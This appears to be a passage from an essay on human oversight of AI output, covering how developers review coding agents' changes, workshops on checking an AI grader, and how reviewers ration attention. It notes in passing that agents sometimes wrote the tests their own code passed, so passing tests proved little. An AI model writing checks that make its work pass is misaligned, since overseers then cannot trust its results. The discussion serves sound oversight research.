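- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, even though the agent had sometimes written the tests.
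- They skimmed the agent's summary and its list of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

A rule that authors must review their own changes would therefore give the first check to people who may only skim. Self-review should still catch broken builds and obvious mistakes, which other reviewers shouldn't have to find. But it can't replace a second reader, particularly one who would question the plan itself.

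### Checking everything when asked to oversee

Without guidance on what to check, people may not ration their attention at all. The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* had 12 participants with grading experience, in four groups of three. They were psychology researchers and former programming tutors from the study authors' own institutions. Each participant got 82 test answers that an AI system had graded and 20 minutes to look for errors, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

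Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI system's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI system, but said the format of the answers had brought back old habits of grading exams. Two groups later designed screens with no "accept" button for individual tests, so overseers would not feel obliged to judge each one.

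On reflection, participants preferred to check only some of the answers, but they disagreed about which. Some would check answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI system to do worst. Others would look for students the system might have failed unfairly, or start with the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade. One participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about lowering people's marks, while another in the same group cared only about preventing unfair fails.

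That disagreement is about *h*, the harm in the ranking rule, so more data on the AI system's accuracy would not settle it. The university has to decide whether an undeserved pass matters as much as an undeserved fail, and tell its overseers what it decided. The workshops recorded what people tried and how they felt about it, so they can't show which approach would catch the most grading errors.

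### Reviewers' habits and the formal rules

Some reviewers already do roughly what the ranking rule recommends. In the Microsoft survey, 36% of respondents said they assessed risk to decide how much attention to give a change, and 40% said they sorted their queue by importance or by where they could contribute most. Developers in the 2025 interviews closely read agents' changes to old, interconnected systems but let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where a mistake does less harm.

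Whether reviewers should put off badly explained changes is harder to judge. The ranking rule assumes that an output goes out unless someone stops it, whereas a pull request usually waits for approval. In a volunteer project, an unread change harms no users, so maintainers can sensibly start with the changes most likely to be worth merging for the time they take. In a company under deadline pressure, a change that a reviewer avoids all week may get a quick approval on Friday, which would leave the most confusing code with the least review.

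A change that annoys reviewers may also be more likely to be wrong. Suppose an ordinary change has a 10% chance of being wrong and takes half an hour to review, while a vaguely described one has a 20% chance and takes an hour. An hour of review then covers the same expected number of errors for both kinds, so the vague change should not drop down the queue. If a one-minute request for a better description cuts its review time to half an hour, the vague change becomes about twice as good a use of the reviewer's time, so asking is better than silently waiting. Putting all AI-authored changes last makes even less sense, because it gives a corrected typo and a new payment rule the same priority.

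Reviewers could once judge risk quickly by how much they trusted the author. One Microsoft interviewee said he had read reliable colleagues' code less rigorously, but now gave every change the scrutiny he would give an intern's, since he couldn't tell how much the author had engaged with it. This is safer than relying on the author's reputation, but it takes as much effort to review a careful engineer's work as a careless one's. Disclosing how AI was used might help reviewers tell how much the author had engaged with a change. Other interviewees doubted this, because it is hard to say how far a change is "AI-authored", and some did not find such labels useful in practice.

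Three in ten respondents at Microsoft had narrowed the part of the codebase they reviewed, which should make them faster and more accurate there, provided that someone else covers the rest. The developers who trusted agents on unfamiliar subjects took a greater risk. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". A reviewer who can't judge the code is unlikely to catch an error, so the overseer should find someone who can.

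Agarwal and colleagues suggest that formal policies can speed up review if they require human approval only for important changes, or slow it down if they require approval for everything. Reviewers' own habits are a sensible starting point for such a policy, but an overseer should test them first. Reviewers could note a reason whenever they skim a change, such as "low risk", "know the author" or "don't know this code". A second person could then closely read a random sample from each group. If the changes skimmed because of a trusted author contain as many faults as the rest, trust in the author is no longer a good reason to skim.
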